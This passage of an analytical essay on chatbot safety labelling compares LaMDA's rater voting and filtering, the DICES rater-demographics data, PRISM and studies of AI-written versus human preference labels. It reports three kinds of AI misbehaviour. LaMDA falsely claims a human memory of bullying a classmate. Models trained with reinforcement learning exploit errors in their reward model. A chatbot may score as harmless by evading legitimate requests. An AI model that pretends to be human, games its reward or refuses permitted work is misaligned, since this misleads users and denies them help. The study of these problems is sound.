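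The list overlaps with Sparrow's rules, but it doesn't forbid the chatbot to pose as human, the subject of over 40% of Sparrow's rule ratings. In an example from Thoppilan and colleagues, a user asks LaMDA whether it has ever bullied anyone. Even after safety training, it claims to have insulted a girl's hair in first grade. LaMDA's raters had no rule against this false memory, which a Sparrow rater would have marked as a violation.

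Participants held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, containing some 48,000 turns. Google told them to talk about anything, to pick a topic they considered sensitive, or to try to provoke unsafe replies. The participants were Google employees and crowdworkers, all in the United States. In an optional survey, 60% of respondents were male and 44% had a graduate or professional degree.

A separate pool of 116 American crowdworkers judged the replies. This group was more mixed. It was 46% female, 41% white and 27% Black, and 23% had no college degree. Sparrow's UK pool was 81% white, and all its members were graduates.

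Thoppilan and colleagues concede that they wrote the safety objectives for American society and that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the crowdworkers. The team also did little to compare the crowdworkers' ratings with experts' and didn't examine patterns of disagreement. Google had told participants that it wouldn't release the data outside the company, which helps explain why outsiders never got the full set of labels.

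### How three votes became one label

For each reply, three crowdworkers answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether it violated each objective. Google scored the reply as safe if, for every objective, at least two of the three answered "no". Two "maybe" answers on the same objective were therefore enough for a reply to be scored as unsafe.

Counting votes separately for each objective can label a reply safe even when every rater considers it unsafe. Suppose a chatbot recommends an unapproved supplement. One rater might object to the health claim, another to the promotion of the product and a third to misinformation. Each objective then has two "no" votes, so the reply counts as safe. If Google had instead counted the raters who objected to anything, the same votes would have made the reply unanimously unsafe. Two datasets that count votes differently can therefore label the same reply differently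 even if their raters agree.

In Google's published counts, 41,810 of the 48,348 labelled turns (about 86%) are safe. The unsafe turns have 5,570 labels for harm, 2,560 for bias and 1,260 for misinformation. That is more labels than unsafe turns, so some turns must have more than one.

### From labels to a safer chatbot

LaMDA both writes replies and rates them. Google fine-tuned the model on examples containing a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality such as "unsafe", and the rating. To check a new draft, the system appends the quality's name and reads the probability the model gives each rating.

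LaMDA drafts several replies and drops those whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and shows the user the best one. Because the safety check comes first, an interesting reply can't make up for being unsafe. Sparrow's scoring formula had no such cut-off.

The labels also shaped the responses LaMDA generated before filtering. Google ran the same classifiers over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from LaMDA's original training text, kept the 800,000 that scored well for safety and quality, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. A consistent mistake by the raters could therefore affect both the responses and the filter.

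Fine-tuning made LaMDA safer at all three model sizes, from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters, while increasing the model's size without fine-tuning barely improved safety. Even the largest fine-tuned model's replies were still much less safe than those of crowdworkers whom Google had asked to write safe replies.

### Why absolute labels depend more on the rater

LaMDA's safety threshold needs absolute labels, because a preference between two replies doesn't show whether either is acceptable. But absolute labels depend on how strict each rater is. Two raters might agree that one reply is a 4 and another a 6 on a ten-point scale of harm. If the strict rater objects to anything above 3 and the lenient one to anything above 5, the strict rater marks both replies unsafe and the lenient one marks only the second. Both raters still prefer the first reply, so their difference in strictness doesn't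 affect the preference. Replacing the rater pool should therefore change absolute labels like LaMDA's more than it changes preferences, at least when the pools differ mainly in strictness and not in what they consider harmful.

### What outsiders can use instead

To rebuild LaMDA's filter, an outside group needs public data in which people judged individual replies. BAD closely matches this format, and a public classifier trained partly on it already exists. But BAD's contributors were trying to draw out offensive language, while LaMDA's objectives also cover bad investment tips and false health claims, which can be polite.

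A mediocre classifier can still make a useful filter. Suppose a classifier catches 83% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 15% of safe ones, roughly the rates implied for DeepMind's BAD classifier. On the mix of turns LaMDA's raters labelled, it would reject about 5,400 unsafe turns and 6,300 safe ones. A red-teaming study that counted every rejected turn as a failure would be badly wrong. False alarms matter much less for a chatbot that can choose another draft, and the bigger problem there is the roughly 1,100 unsafe turns the classifier would miss.

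DiaSafety and ProsocialDialog, two public dialogue datasets with safety labels, are also candidates. Before using either, a group would need to check whether its labels apply to the chatbot's reply, the user's message or the whole conversation, since LaMDA's filter has to classify the reply.

Copying LaMDA's architecture is much easier than rebuilding its safety training. Thoppilan and colleagues publish the number of layers and their dimensions, so a programmer can write the network from the paper. But that code contains no human judgements, and LaMDA had the same architecture before its safety training. To rebuild that training, a project also needs labelled replies, a classifier trained on them, and either a filter or a set of filtered dialogues for fine-tuning.

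### DICES: the same conversations, many more raters

In 2023, Google released 1,340 conversations from the LaMDA corpus with new ratings. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two parts, DICES-990 and DICES-350, named after the number of conversations in each. Raters judged only the chatbot's last reply in each conversation, so the release is far too small to replace LaMDA's 48,000 labelled turns. An outside group could still use it to test a classifier trained on other data.

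| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters recruited | 173 in the US and India | 123 in the US |
| Raters removed for poor quality | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 104 after removals |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Balanced by | Country and gender | Race, gender and age group |

A rater's overall verdict is "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any safety question. In DICES-350, just over 60% of verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

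Google removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, a companion paper by the same team (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), lists unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as another warning sign. Although the flagged raters' answers were then checked by hand, a dataset meant to preserve disagreement may have lost some sincere dissenters.

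Comparing the rater counts before and after the removals shows that 14 of the 19 people removed from DICES-350 were men and none were Latine. In the final data, Latine raters had the highest agreement on a measure that corrects for chance, but White raters had the highest on two simpler measures.

### Trained raters and the public

The largest difference in DICES is between the public and Google's in-house trust and safety experts, who write rating guidelines. These experts also labelled all 350 conversations, with one expert giving each label and five others verifying it. Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. On 30%, only the experts considered the reply unsafe, and on 4% only the crowd did.

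Random mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap, because they would mostly cancel out among 104 people and wouldn't favour one side so heavily. The experts were either applying a stricter standard or noticing problems that most people missed. The majority rule also contributes, since a reply counts as safe even if 45% of the crowd objected to it. A developer could close part of the gap by lowering the share of objections needed to mark a reply unsafe.

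Training seems to have a milder effect on preferences. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) had two groups compare pairs of chatbot replies to 209 prompts. One group was made up of highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training, and the other of people hired from the general public. Each group could call the first reply better, worse or equal.

The groups gave the same judgement 70% of the time and opposite judgements only 4.5% of the time. In the remaining cases, one group saw a tie and the other didn't. Excluding ties, Yan and colleagues report 77% consistent and 6.5% opposite judgements. Those figures don't add up to 100%, so they apparently still include cases where just one group saw a tie. When both groups picked a winner, they must have picked the same one about 92% of the time (77 / 83.5). Most of their disagreements were therefore about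 whether to call a tie.

The comparison is limited as evidence about safety because the listed categories are general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics, where there is often a single correct answer. The groups also differed in education and training, so the 30% can't be attributed to training alone.

### A majority label that changes with the pool

One conversation in DICES-350 shows how much safety ratings can differ by race. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 61 of the 104 raters called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Black raters were more likely than White raters to call it unsafe (70% versus 36%).

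The table shows what different pools would have done with this reply. The last column is the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters call it unsafe, a simplified version of LaMDA's voting. With p as the share of the pool who call the reply unsafe, that chance is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

| Pool | Call the reply unsafe | Does a majority? | Chance that three raters label it unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
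| All 104 raters | 59% | Yes | 63% |
| The 23 Black raters | 70% | Yes | 78% |
| The 25 White raters | 36% | No | 30% |
| Hypothetical pool, 81% White | 42% | No | 38% |

The hypothetical pool has the same White share as Sparrow's raters, and everyone else in it answers like the non-White DICES raters. With only the racial mix changed, the label is no longer unsafe. Real British raters might answer differently from this pool, since lynching has a particular history in the United States.

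The table also shows how unreliable three votes are when raters are divided. Two groups of three raters drawn at random from the full DICES pool would give this reply different labels about 47% of the time. If a substitute label differs from LaMDA's on a reply like this, the cause may be a different rater pool or simply a different three raters.

Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such gaps occur. Among 350 conversations, a few gaps this wide between two groups of about 25 people would probably appear by chance. A real difference is plausible here given the subject, as Homan and colleagues argue by citing the history of violence against Black Americans.

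### How large are the effects on average?

Homan and colleagues analysed about 101,000 ratings by 252 people across both parts of DICES. They used a multilevel model, a type of regression, to estimate the additional effect of raters' demographic traits after allowing for some raters being stricter and some conversations being worse than others.

Race alone had no clear effect after controlling for the other traits, except in a catch-all group of seven people. The estimated probability that male and female raters differ at all was 89%, but the probability of a large difference was 38%.

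Combinations of traits mattered more. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were much more likely than White raters to give a rating other than "safe". Grouping all these women as "Asian" could easily have hidden both effects, because they run in opposite directions.

The South Asian result may reflect country as much as ethnicity. Many of the raters were in India, but Homan and colleagues' models don't include country as a separate factor. Some groups are also very small, such as the ten Indigenous raters, so a few unusual individuals could strongly affect their group's results.

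Age had a strong effect, but its direction is unclear. According to the text, each older age group gave about 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but according to the corresponding graph's caption, "unsafe" ratings fall with age. Both can be right only if older raters chose "unsure" much more often.

It is unclear how much of the disagreement demographics explain overall. A model with only the identities of the rater and the conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation, and adding demographic traits and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. A rater's identity already captures the effect of their age or race, so the small rise doesn't prove that demographics are unimportant. A model with only the traits and the phase accounted for 28%, but this can't be credited to demographics, because the phase had the largest effect of any factor and the last phase used different conversations as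 well as different raters.

### Later analyses of DICES

Several later papers suggest that demographic differences are weaker in DICES than in other data. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares DICES with a large dataset of toxicity ratings for online comments. Agreement among raters was similarly low in both, with an alpha of 0.24 for DICES and 0.27 for the toxicity data. Demographic traits, especially age, strongly predicted the toxicity ratings but only weakly predicted those in DICES. Low agreement therefore doesn't show that demographic groups disagree, since people within each group may disagree just as much.

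That analysis used all 123 ratings per conversation, including those from the 19 people Google had removed. Careless ratings would lower the agreement figure and could hide a demographic pattern, so the true signal may be somewhat stronger.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examines polarisation, in which raters split into opposing camps. Most DICES conversations were not polarised, but two datasets of toxicity and hate speech ratings contained many polarising items. Those datasets have far fewer raters per item, and a handful of raters can look split when a hundred would not, so part of the difference may come from the number of raters. Still, the DICES result suggests that the lynching conversation is an exception within that dataset.

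Subject matter could explain some of the difference. DeepMind's STAR project also found a clearer gap between raters from targeted groups and other raters on hate speech than on stereotypes. DICES mixes conversations about race, which make up nearly 22% of DICES-350, with banter and conversations about politics, medicine and misinformation. There is little reason to expect a rater's race to affect a judgement about medical misinformation, and averaging over these topics would dilute an effect limited to one of them.

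Some of the disagreement may come from the task itself. DICES raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, so a polite refusal should count as safe even if the user's message was vile. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* models individual DICES raters' decisions separately to look for misapplied instructions and ambiguous rules. If some raters were judging the user's message instead of the reply, clearer instructions would help more than a different demographic mix.

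### Comparing countries and other kinds of data

Research on image generators also finds low agreement among the public. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of 31,980 responses from raters in 30 demographic groups to 1,000 pairs of prompts and images. Its reliability score was 0.24. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports low agreement across the main demographic groups, while on average about four in five experts gave each pair the same rating. As in DICES, expertise seems to matter a great deal, though people may react differently to images than to chatbot replies.

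PRISM is the main resource for comparing preferences between chatbot replies across countries. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes feedback from 1,500 English-speaking people, including samples that match the census populations of the UK and the US. Each rating links to the rater's profile. Researchers could use the two national samples to check whether a British pool like Sparrow's and an American pool like Anthropic's prefer different replies.

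PRISM's participants had no guidelines on what makes a reply good, so their ratings reflect their own standards. This makes the data useful for studying differences between people, but less useful for predicting how they would rate replies under detailed rules like LaMDA's. The project also sought out controversial and value-laden subjects, on which people disagree more than on ordinary requests. Because all the participants spoke English, PRISM probably understates the differences between countries.

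It is still unclear how much a rater's country affects safety labels. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reviews safety datasets that record where raters come from. None of the studies balanced their raters by both cultural background and the usual demographic traits of ethnicity, age and gender. Only one used a robust method such as multilevel regression to measure the effect of culture on disagreement, and none accounted for all the usual traits. If the Indian raters in such a study are younger than the American ones, for example, an effect of age could be mistaken for one of culture.

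## AI-written preferences: Google's RLAIF and outside tests of it

Google has also tested using a language model instead of human raters to label preferences. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a language model choose between replies and trained a chatbot on the choices, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Anthropic had introduced the idea in Constitutional AI, but it trained its reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences, so its results couldn't be used to compare the two. The Google researchers trained separate models on human and AI preferences.

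For the dialogue tests, Google took its human labels from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF data rather than its own raters. An outside group can therefore start from the same conversations and human labels as Google, which it can't do for LaMDA or Sparrow. Google also sold access to PaLM 2, the family of models it used, but warned that the models could change and that results might not reproduce exactly.

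### How a model labels a comparison

The labeller was PaLM 2 Large, which Google had trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning. A program showed it a conversation and two replies numbered 1 and 2, then read the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next word. Because language models tend to favour one position, the program repeated this with the replies swapped and averaged each reply's two probabilities. For example, a reply that got 0.8 when shown first and 0.5 when shown second would get a label of 0.65.

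The order of the options affects small models a lot. On a summarising task where each pair was shown in both orders, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of comparisons, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so in 56%. In these cases, the large model nearly always chose the first position and the small model nearly always chose the second.

For harmlessness, the labeller must say which reply is more harmful, the same question Anthropic's crowdworkers answered. The prompt doesn't define harm, but it includes two worked examples. In one, a user asks how to embezzle money. One reply describes a method, and in the other the chatbot claims that it doesn't work that way and asks the user to explain. The first is marked as more harmful, so the labeller learns from the prompt to treat a confused non-answer as safer. HH-RLHF's own labels often favour such replies too.

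With the two examples, PaLM 2 Large matched the crowdworkers' harmlessness choices 72.1% of the time, up from 69.4% without them. Detailed instructions alone raised agreement only to 70.1%. Lee and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy enough to grasp without detailed instructions. The instructions may also have helped little because Anthropic had given its crowdworkers no definition of harm to follow.

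That looks respectable next to the 63% that Anthropic's own researchers managed, though on a different and possibly harder sample.

### What Google found

Google started both chatbots from the same version of PaLM 2 Extra-Small. It trained two reward models on the same pairs of replies, one with the crowdworkers' choices and the other with PaLM 2 Large's, and then ran the same reinforcement learning with each. Three human raters judged each item. The table shows how often raters preferred one model's output to another's.

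| Comparison | Summarising Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels over the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels over the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels over human labels | 50% | 52% |

AI and human labels gave practically the same result. Some of the gain over the starting model came from longer outputs, especially in summarising, where correcting for length cut the win rates from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%. The correction had little effect on the comparison between the two kinds of label.

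For harmlessness, raters judged each reply separately as harmless or harmful, because many pairs were equally safe. They judged 64% of the starting model's replies harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. Lee and colleagues report that the 12-point difference between training on human and AI labels is statistically significant, and it grew slightly after the correction for length.

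This comes close to replacing only the labels, since both branches used the same replies, models, algorithm and judges. But an AI label can be a fraction such as 0.65, while each human label was all or nothing, so the AI labels also gave the reward model information about which comparisons were close. Google also chose the final version of every model partly by asking a language model to compare its responses with the starting model's, so AI judgements had some influence on the human-label branch too.

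The 88% harmless rate may not mean that PaLM 2 judged harm better than the human raters, because Google scored these chatbots only on harmlessness, and an evasive chatbot does well on that measure. If the AI labels ranked evasive replies higher than the human labels did, training on them could have made the chatbot harmless more often but less useful. Counting how often each chatbot refused safe requests would have settled this.

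The judges may also have understood harm differently than Anthropic's crowdworkers did. The reward model trained on human labels predicted the crowdworkers' choices on unseen harmlessness comparisons better than the one trained on AI labels (72.1% versus 69.7%), but the judges found the chatbot trained with it less harmless. A team that used HH-RLHF to choose between the two reward models would therefore have picked the one that led to the chatbot the judges considered more harmful.

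Agreement with human labels was an unreliable guide in the summarising tests too. When Google improved the labelling prompt, agreement rose from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people preferred the resulting summaries 59% of the time. But with the new labels, the reward model's accuracy on unseen human preferences fell from 77.9% to 74.2%.

### Smaller labellers and mixed labels

PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a weak labeller, agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary comparisons, but the model trained on its labels still beat the starting model 68% of the time. The model trained with the large labeller did so 71% of the time, which wasn't significantly better.

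Google also tried skipping the reward model. In this version, which it calls direct RLAIF, the labeller gives each new response a score from 1 to 10 during training:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

The method weights each possible rating by its probability, so a response with a 30% chance of a 7 and a 70% chance of an 8 scores 7.7. It beat the starting model 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. Google didn't report a harmlessness test of the method.

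*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that scoring responses individually and choosing between them gave conflicting results in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. A team that switches from preferences to scores may therefore change its labels considerably, even if it keeps the same labeller. The paper also found that the choice between the two methods affects how models rank in later evaluations.

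Google tested adding AI labels to human ones in one experiment, again on summaries, and found no benefit. The model trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained on human labels alone, a difference within the margin of error.

AI labels are attractive mainly because they are cheaper than human ones. Lee and colleagues estimated that each comparison costs 6 cents with GPT-4 and 67 cents with a human annotation service, excluding the cost of training annotators or setting up the model. They still recommend trained human experts as the gold standard in areas such as medicine and law, where a labeller's biases could do serious harm.

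### How much of the gain comes from a stronger model

Google's labeller was much larger than the chatbot it helped to train, so some of the improvement over the starting model might have come from access to a stronger model. That stronger model could have helped more simply, by writing answers for the chatbot to imitate. Sharma, Keh and colleagues at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024).

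They used about 46,000 requests that people had made to ChatGPT. In the usual open-source recipe, a base model first learns to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, and then a stronger model such as GPT-4 compares pairs of answers to supply preferences. They used 10% of the requests for the first step and the rest for the second, and trained on the preferences with DPO. AI feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for some base models.

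The team then had GPT-4 write the answers as well. Models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers matched or beat models trained on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's preferences. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, preference training added "little to no benefit". A test with Claude in both roles gave a similar result.

GPT-4 or Claude also judged the final models, using the same prompt that had produced the training preferences. This should have favoured the models trained on those preferences, which makes the result more convincing. But no people judged the answers, and the judge may have given higher ratings to models that imitated its own writing.

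Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a simulated problem, in which a student's answers rank around the 40th percentile and a teacher's around the 80th. Preferences between the student's own answers can teach it which are best, but if none is very good, copying the teacher works better. The illustration only partly fits their experiment, because each pair there included one answer from the teacher.

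The base model also mattered far more than the source of the compared answers. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons with a reference model after training on preferences between its own answers and the teacher's, and 68.5% when Llama 7B's answers replaced its own. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. A group that reran preference training on a different base model could easily see the win rate change by 20 points for reasons unrelated to the labels.

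The study doesn't overturn Google's comparison of human and AI labels, because both of Google's branches started from the same model. But it raises doubts about how much either branch gained from the preferences themselves, since Lee and colleagues don't report a run in which the small model simply imitated PaLM 2 Large. However, in the helpfulness test of direct RLAIF, the labeller and the starting chatbot were the same model, so no stronger model was involved, and people still preferred the trained version 66% of the time. Longer answers may account for part of that gain.

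The tasks also differ. Sharma and colleagues tested ordinary requests and didn't measure harmlessness. None of their runs used human labels, and they caution against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two good answers than to write one, whereas a strong language model can write a good answer at least as easily as compare two.

### The same methods on human and simulated labels

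A researcher who uses AI labels to choose between training methods needs to know whether human labels would lead to the same choice. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AlpacaFarm* by running several methods twice, once with human labels and once with simulated ones.

All the methods started from LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of requests and answers. The model then wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 requests. For the human labels, the team recruited 16 people on Mechanical Turk who had agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test comparisons, and later dropped one. For the simulated labels, the team built 13 annotators from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, each with a different prompt, and reversed a quarter of their choices at random.

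The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Language models supplied both the training preferences and the final judgements for the middle column, and people supplied both for the last column.

| Method | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers, chosen by the reward model | 45.0% | 50.7% |
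| Fine-tuning on answers the reward model chose | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples, no preferences | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting model, no preferences | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The four methods that used preferences ranked in the same order in both columns. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98, but that figure includes models such as GPT-4 that they evaluated without training. For the six models in the table, the correlation is 0.94, because the two that didn't use preferences are in reverse order in the second column.

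The simulation was less accurate about the size of the gains. Fine-tuning on answers chosen by the reward model improved on the starting model by 5.2 points in simulation but by only 1.4 with people, which is within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers made no difference in simulation but lowered performance by 6.4 points with people. A researcher relying on the simulation would have ranked the methods correctly but misjudged whether some were worth using.

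Another test used human judges throughout and changed only the source of the training labels for PPO. The starting model won 44% of comparisons. Training on human labels raised this to 55%, and training on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt raised it to 50%. Training on labels from the simulated annotators, with a quarter of their choices reversed, gave 43%, so those annotators were useful for comparing methods but not for training a chatbot.

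In AlpacaFarm, human labels did better than GPT-4's, whereas Google found no difference between human and AI labels on helpfulness. The choice of judges may partly explain this. AlpacaFarm's judges appear to have come from the same small pool of people who supplied the labels, so the human-label model would have been trained on its judges' own preferences. Google's raters had no such connection to the Anthropic crowdworkers who supplied its human labels.

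None of this tested safety. The team took its Anthropic evaluation questions from the helpfulness data, and it removed toxic and unsafe requests from the real user requests it used to check its results.

### Why the simulation needed noise

GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). But it gave a misleading picture of training because its judgments were too consistent.

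With human labels, pushing a model towards higher reward scores improved its answers at first, then made them worse as the model began to exploit errors in the reward model, a problem called over-optimisation. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate kept rising, and choosing the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the result with people.

Using 13 different annotators wasn't enough to reproduce the decline, but reversing labels at random did reproduce it. The team chose to reverse 25% of labels because that was the lowest rate it tried that produced over-optimisation (17.5% did not). The match with human data on this point is therefore partly the result of tuning.

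The reversals also made the simulated annotators noisier than people. A human judgement differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 26% for the 13 simulated annotators without reversals and 43% with them. The random noise seems to have substituted for something else in human judgement, perhaps mistakes that are more common on certain kinds of answer.

The effect of random reversals is easy to calculate. Suppose a rater prefers answer A with probability p, and a share e of labels is then reversed. The recorded label favours A if the rater chose A and the label stayed the same, or chose B and the label changed:

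(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.25, the result is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. A reward model learns the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), as the gap between the two answers' scores, so the gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85.

| Rater's preference for A | After reversing 25% of labels | Score gap before | Score gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 70% | 2.20 | 0.85 |
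| 99% | 74.5% | 4.60 | 1.07 |

Answer A stays ahead in every row, so with unlimited data the reward model would still rank the answers correctly. With limited data, the true differences are smaller relative to chance errors. Settling a close comparison takes about four times as many labels, because the margin over 50% has halved. A model that searches for the highest score will find more answers that score high by chance.

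Noisy labels shrink the score gap most in the clearest comparisons. This is a particular problem for safety, where one reply may explain how to make a poison and the other may refuse. Suppose 99% of raters consider the refusal safer, and a separate helpfulness score gives the dangerous reply a lead of 1.5. A reward model trained on clean labels scores the refusal 4.60 higher for safety, so the refusal wins if the developer adds the two scores. A reward model trained on noisy labels still ranks the refusal as safer, but by only 1.07, so the dangerous reply wins.

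Smaller gaps also make reinforcement learning more sensitive to its other settings, because the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model has a larger effect when the rewards are small. Dubois and colleagues used a penalty ten times weaker with simulated labels than with human ones, and attribute the need for different settings to the scale of the rewards. A group that replaced the labels but kept the original penalty could get a poor result and wrongly blame the labels' content.

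The same formula shows how noise in the human labels limits measured agreement. If a labeller is right with probability a, and a share e of the human labels is wrong at random, the labeller matches the human labels with probability e + (1 − 2e)a. PaLM 2 Large matched 72.1% of the harmlessness labels. In Song and colleagues' audit, Gemini rejected roughly 15% of HH-RLHF labels. If 15% of the harmlessness labels were wrong, PaLM 2 would have been right about 82% of the time, and if 25% were wrong, about 94%.

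That could explain how AI labels that often contradicted the crowdworkers produced a chatbot that other people judged more harmless. But it assumes that each comparison has a right answer and that the crowdworkers' errors were random rather than caused by a consistent preference for a certain kind of reply. Language models also consistently favour certain kinds of reply. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators favoured answers written by the same model they ran on, and both they and people preferred longer answers more than 60% of the time.

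### Synthetic and human labels on safety tests

Some synthetic preferences don't require a judgement. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2024) had a model answer a request, then write a slightly different request and answer that too. If the original request is for a vegetarian curry recipe, the second answer might be a good recipe for chicken curry. The second answer should be worse for the original request, so a program can mark the first answer as preferred.

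The team used such pairs to train Llama 3 70B as a judge. For each pair, the model wrote up to 15 explanations, each with a verdict. The program kept one that reached the expected verdict, and the team fine-tuned the model on the kept explanations and verdicts. The team then repeated the process with the improved judge. For comparison, it ran the same procedure on HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's human-labelled dataset. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

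| Round | Overall, synthetic | Overall, human | Safety, synthetic | Safety, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.9% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 88.8% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 86.3% | 89.5% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 89.7% | 91.2% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 87.0% | 90.5% | 91.6% |
| 5 | 88.3% | no result | 91.5% | no result |

Wang and colleagues conclude that synthetic labels did better, and on the overall score they did from the third round on. On safety, human labels led in every round with results for both. That lead had shrunk to 1.1 points by the fourth round, about 8 of the 740 test pairs, so it would be fairer to call the two kinds of label equal. The datasets also contain different requests and answers, so even a larger gap wouldn't show that the source of the labels caused it.

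In another experiment, the Meta team trained the same judge on one kind of data at a time. The results cast doubt on whether the safety score measures the labels' quality at all.

| Training data | RewardBench safety |
|---|---|
| None | 69.2% |
| Right and wrong answers to maths problems | 79.4% |
| Synthetic pairs, reasoning requests | 84.2% |
| Synthetic pairs, coding requests | 85.3% |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness comparisons, human labels | 87.0% |

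Training on maths answers, which contain no information about harm, raised the safety score by 10 points. Llama 3 had already gone through safety training, so it had presumably learned a good deal about harmful requests and needed training in comparing answers. Anthropic's human harmlessness labels beat synthetic labels on coding requests by only 1.7 points.

For the same reason, "without human annotation" describes only the last stage of this method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a starting model that already reflects human preferences reasonably well. That model therefore already contains some of the human judgement that the synthetic labels replace.

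The most direct recent comparison for safety is still Li and colleagues' 2025 experiment, in which AI-written labels made a reward model worse on safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Google's harmlessness test didn't check for this side effect, so its published figures wouldn't show it.

The replies in synthetic datasets can also cause problems. *More is Less* (2025) examines how the source of the replies, separately from their labelling, affects safety after DPO. It measures how easily a simple classifier can tell preferred replies from rejected ones. If a strong model wrote all the preferred replies and a weak model wrote the rest, a chatbot could learn to copy the strong model's style without learning what makes a reply safe, even if every label were correct. The paper warns against mixing several models' replies in safety data. Sharma and colleagues paired a teacher model's answer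 with a student model's, so their preference data could have had a similar weakness.

Other researchers combine human and AI labels. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) describes training a small model on labelled comparisons and having it label a much larger set. Researchers at Meta mixed synthetic pairs with HelpSteer2 in various proportions and got safety scores between 84.7% and 89.1%, compared with 88.8% for HelpSteer2's human labels alone.

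*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats AI labels as approximations of the probability that a person would prefer each reply. It describes a 2026 method that uses a small set of high-quality human labels to correct a large set of biased AI labels, and that is mathematically guaranteed to recover human preferences. Safety researchers would still need the small set of human labels, and HH-RLHF's disputed labels may not be good enough.
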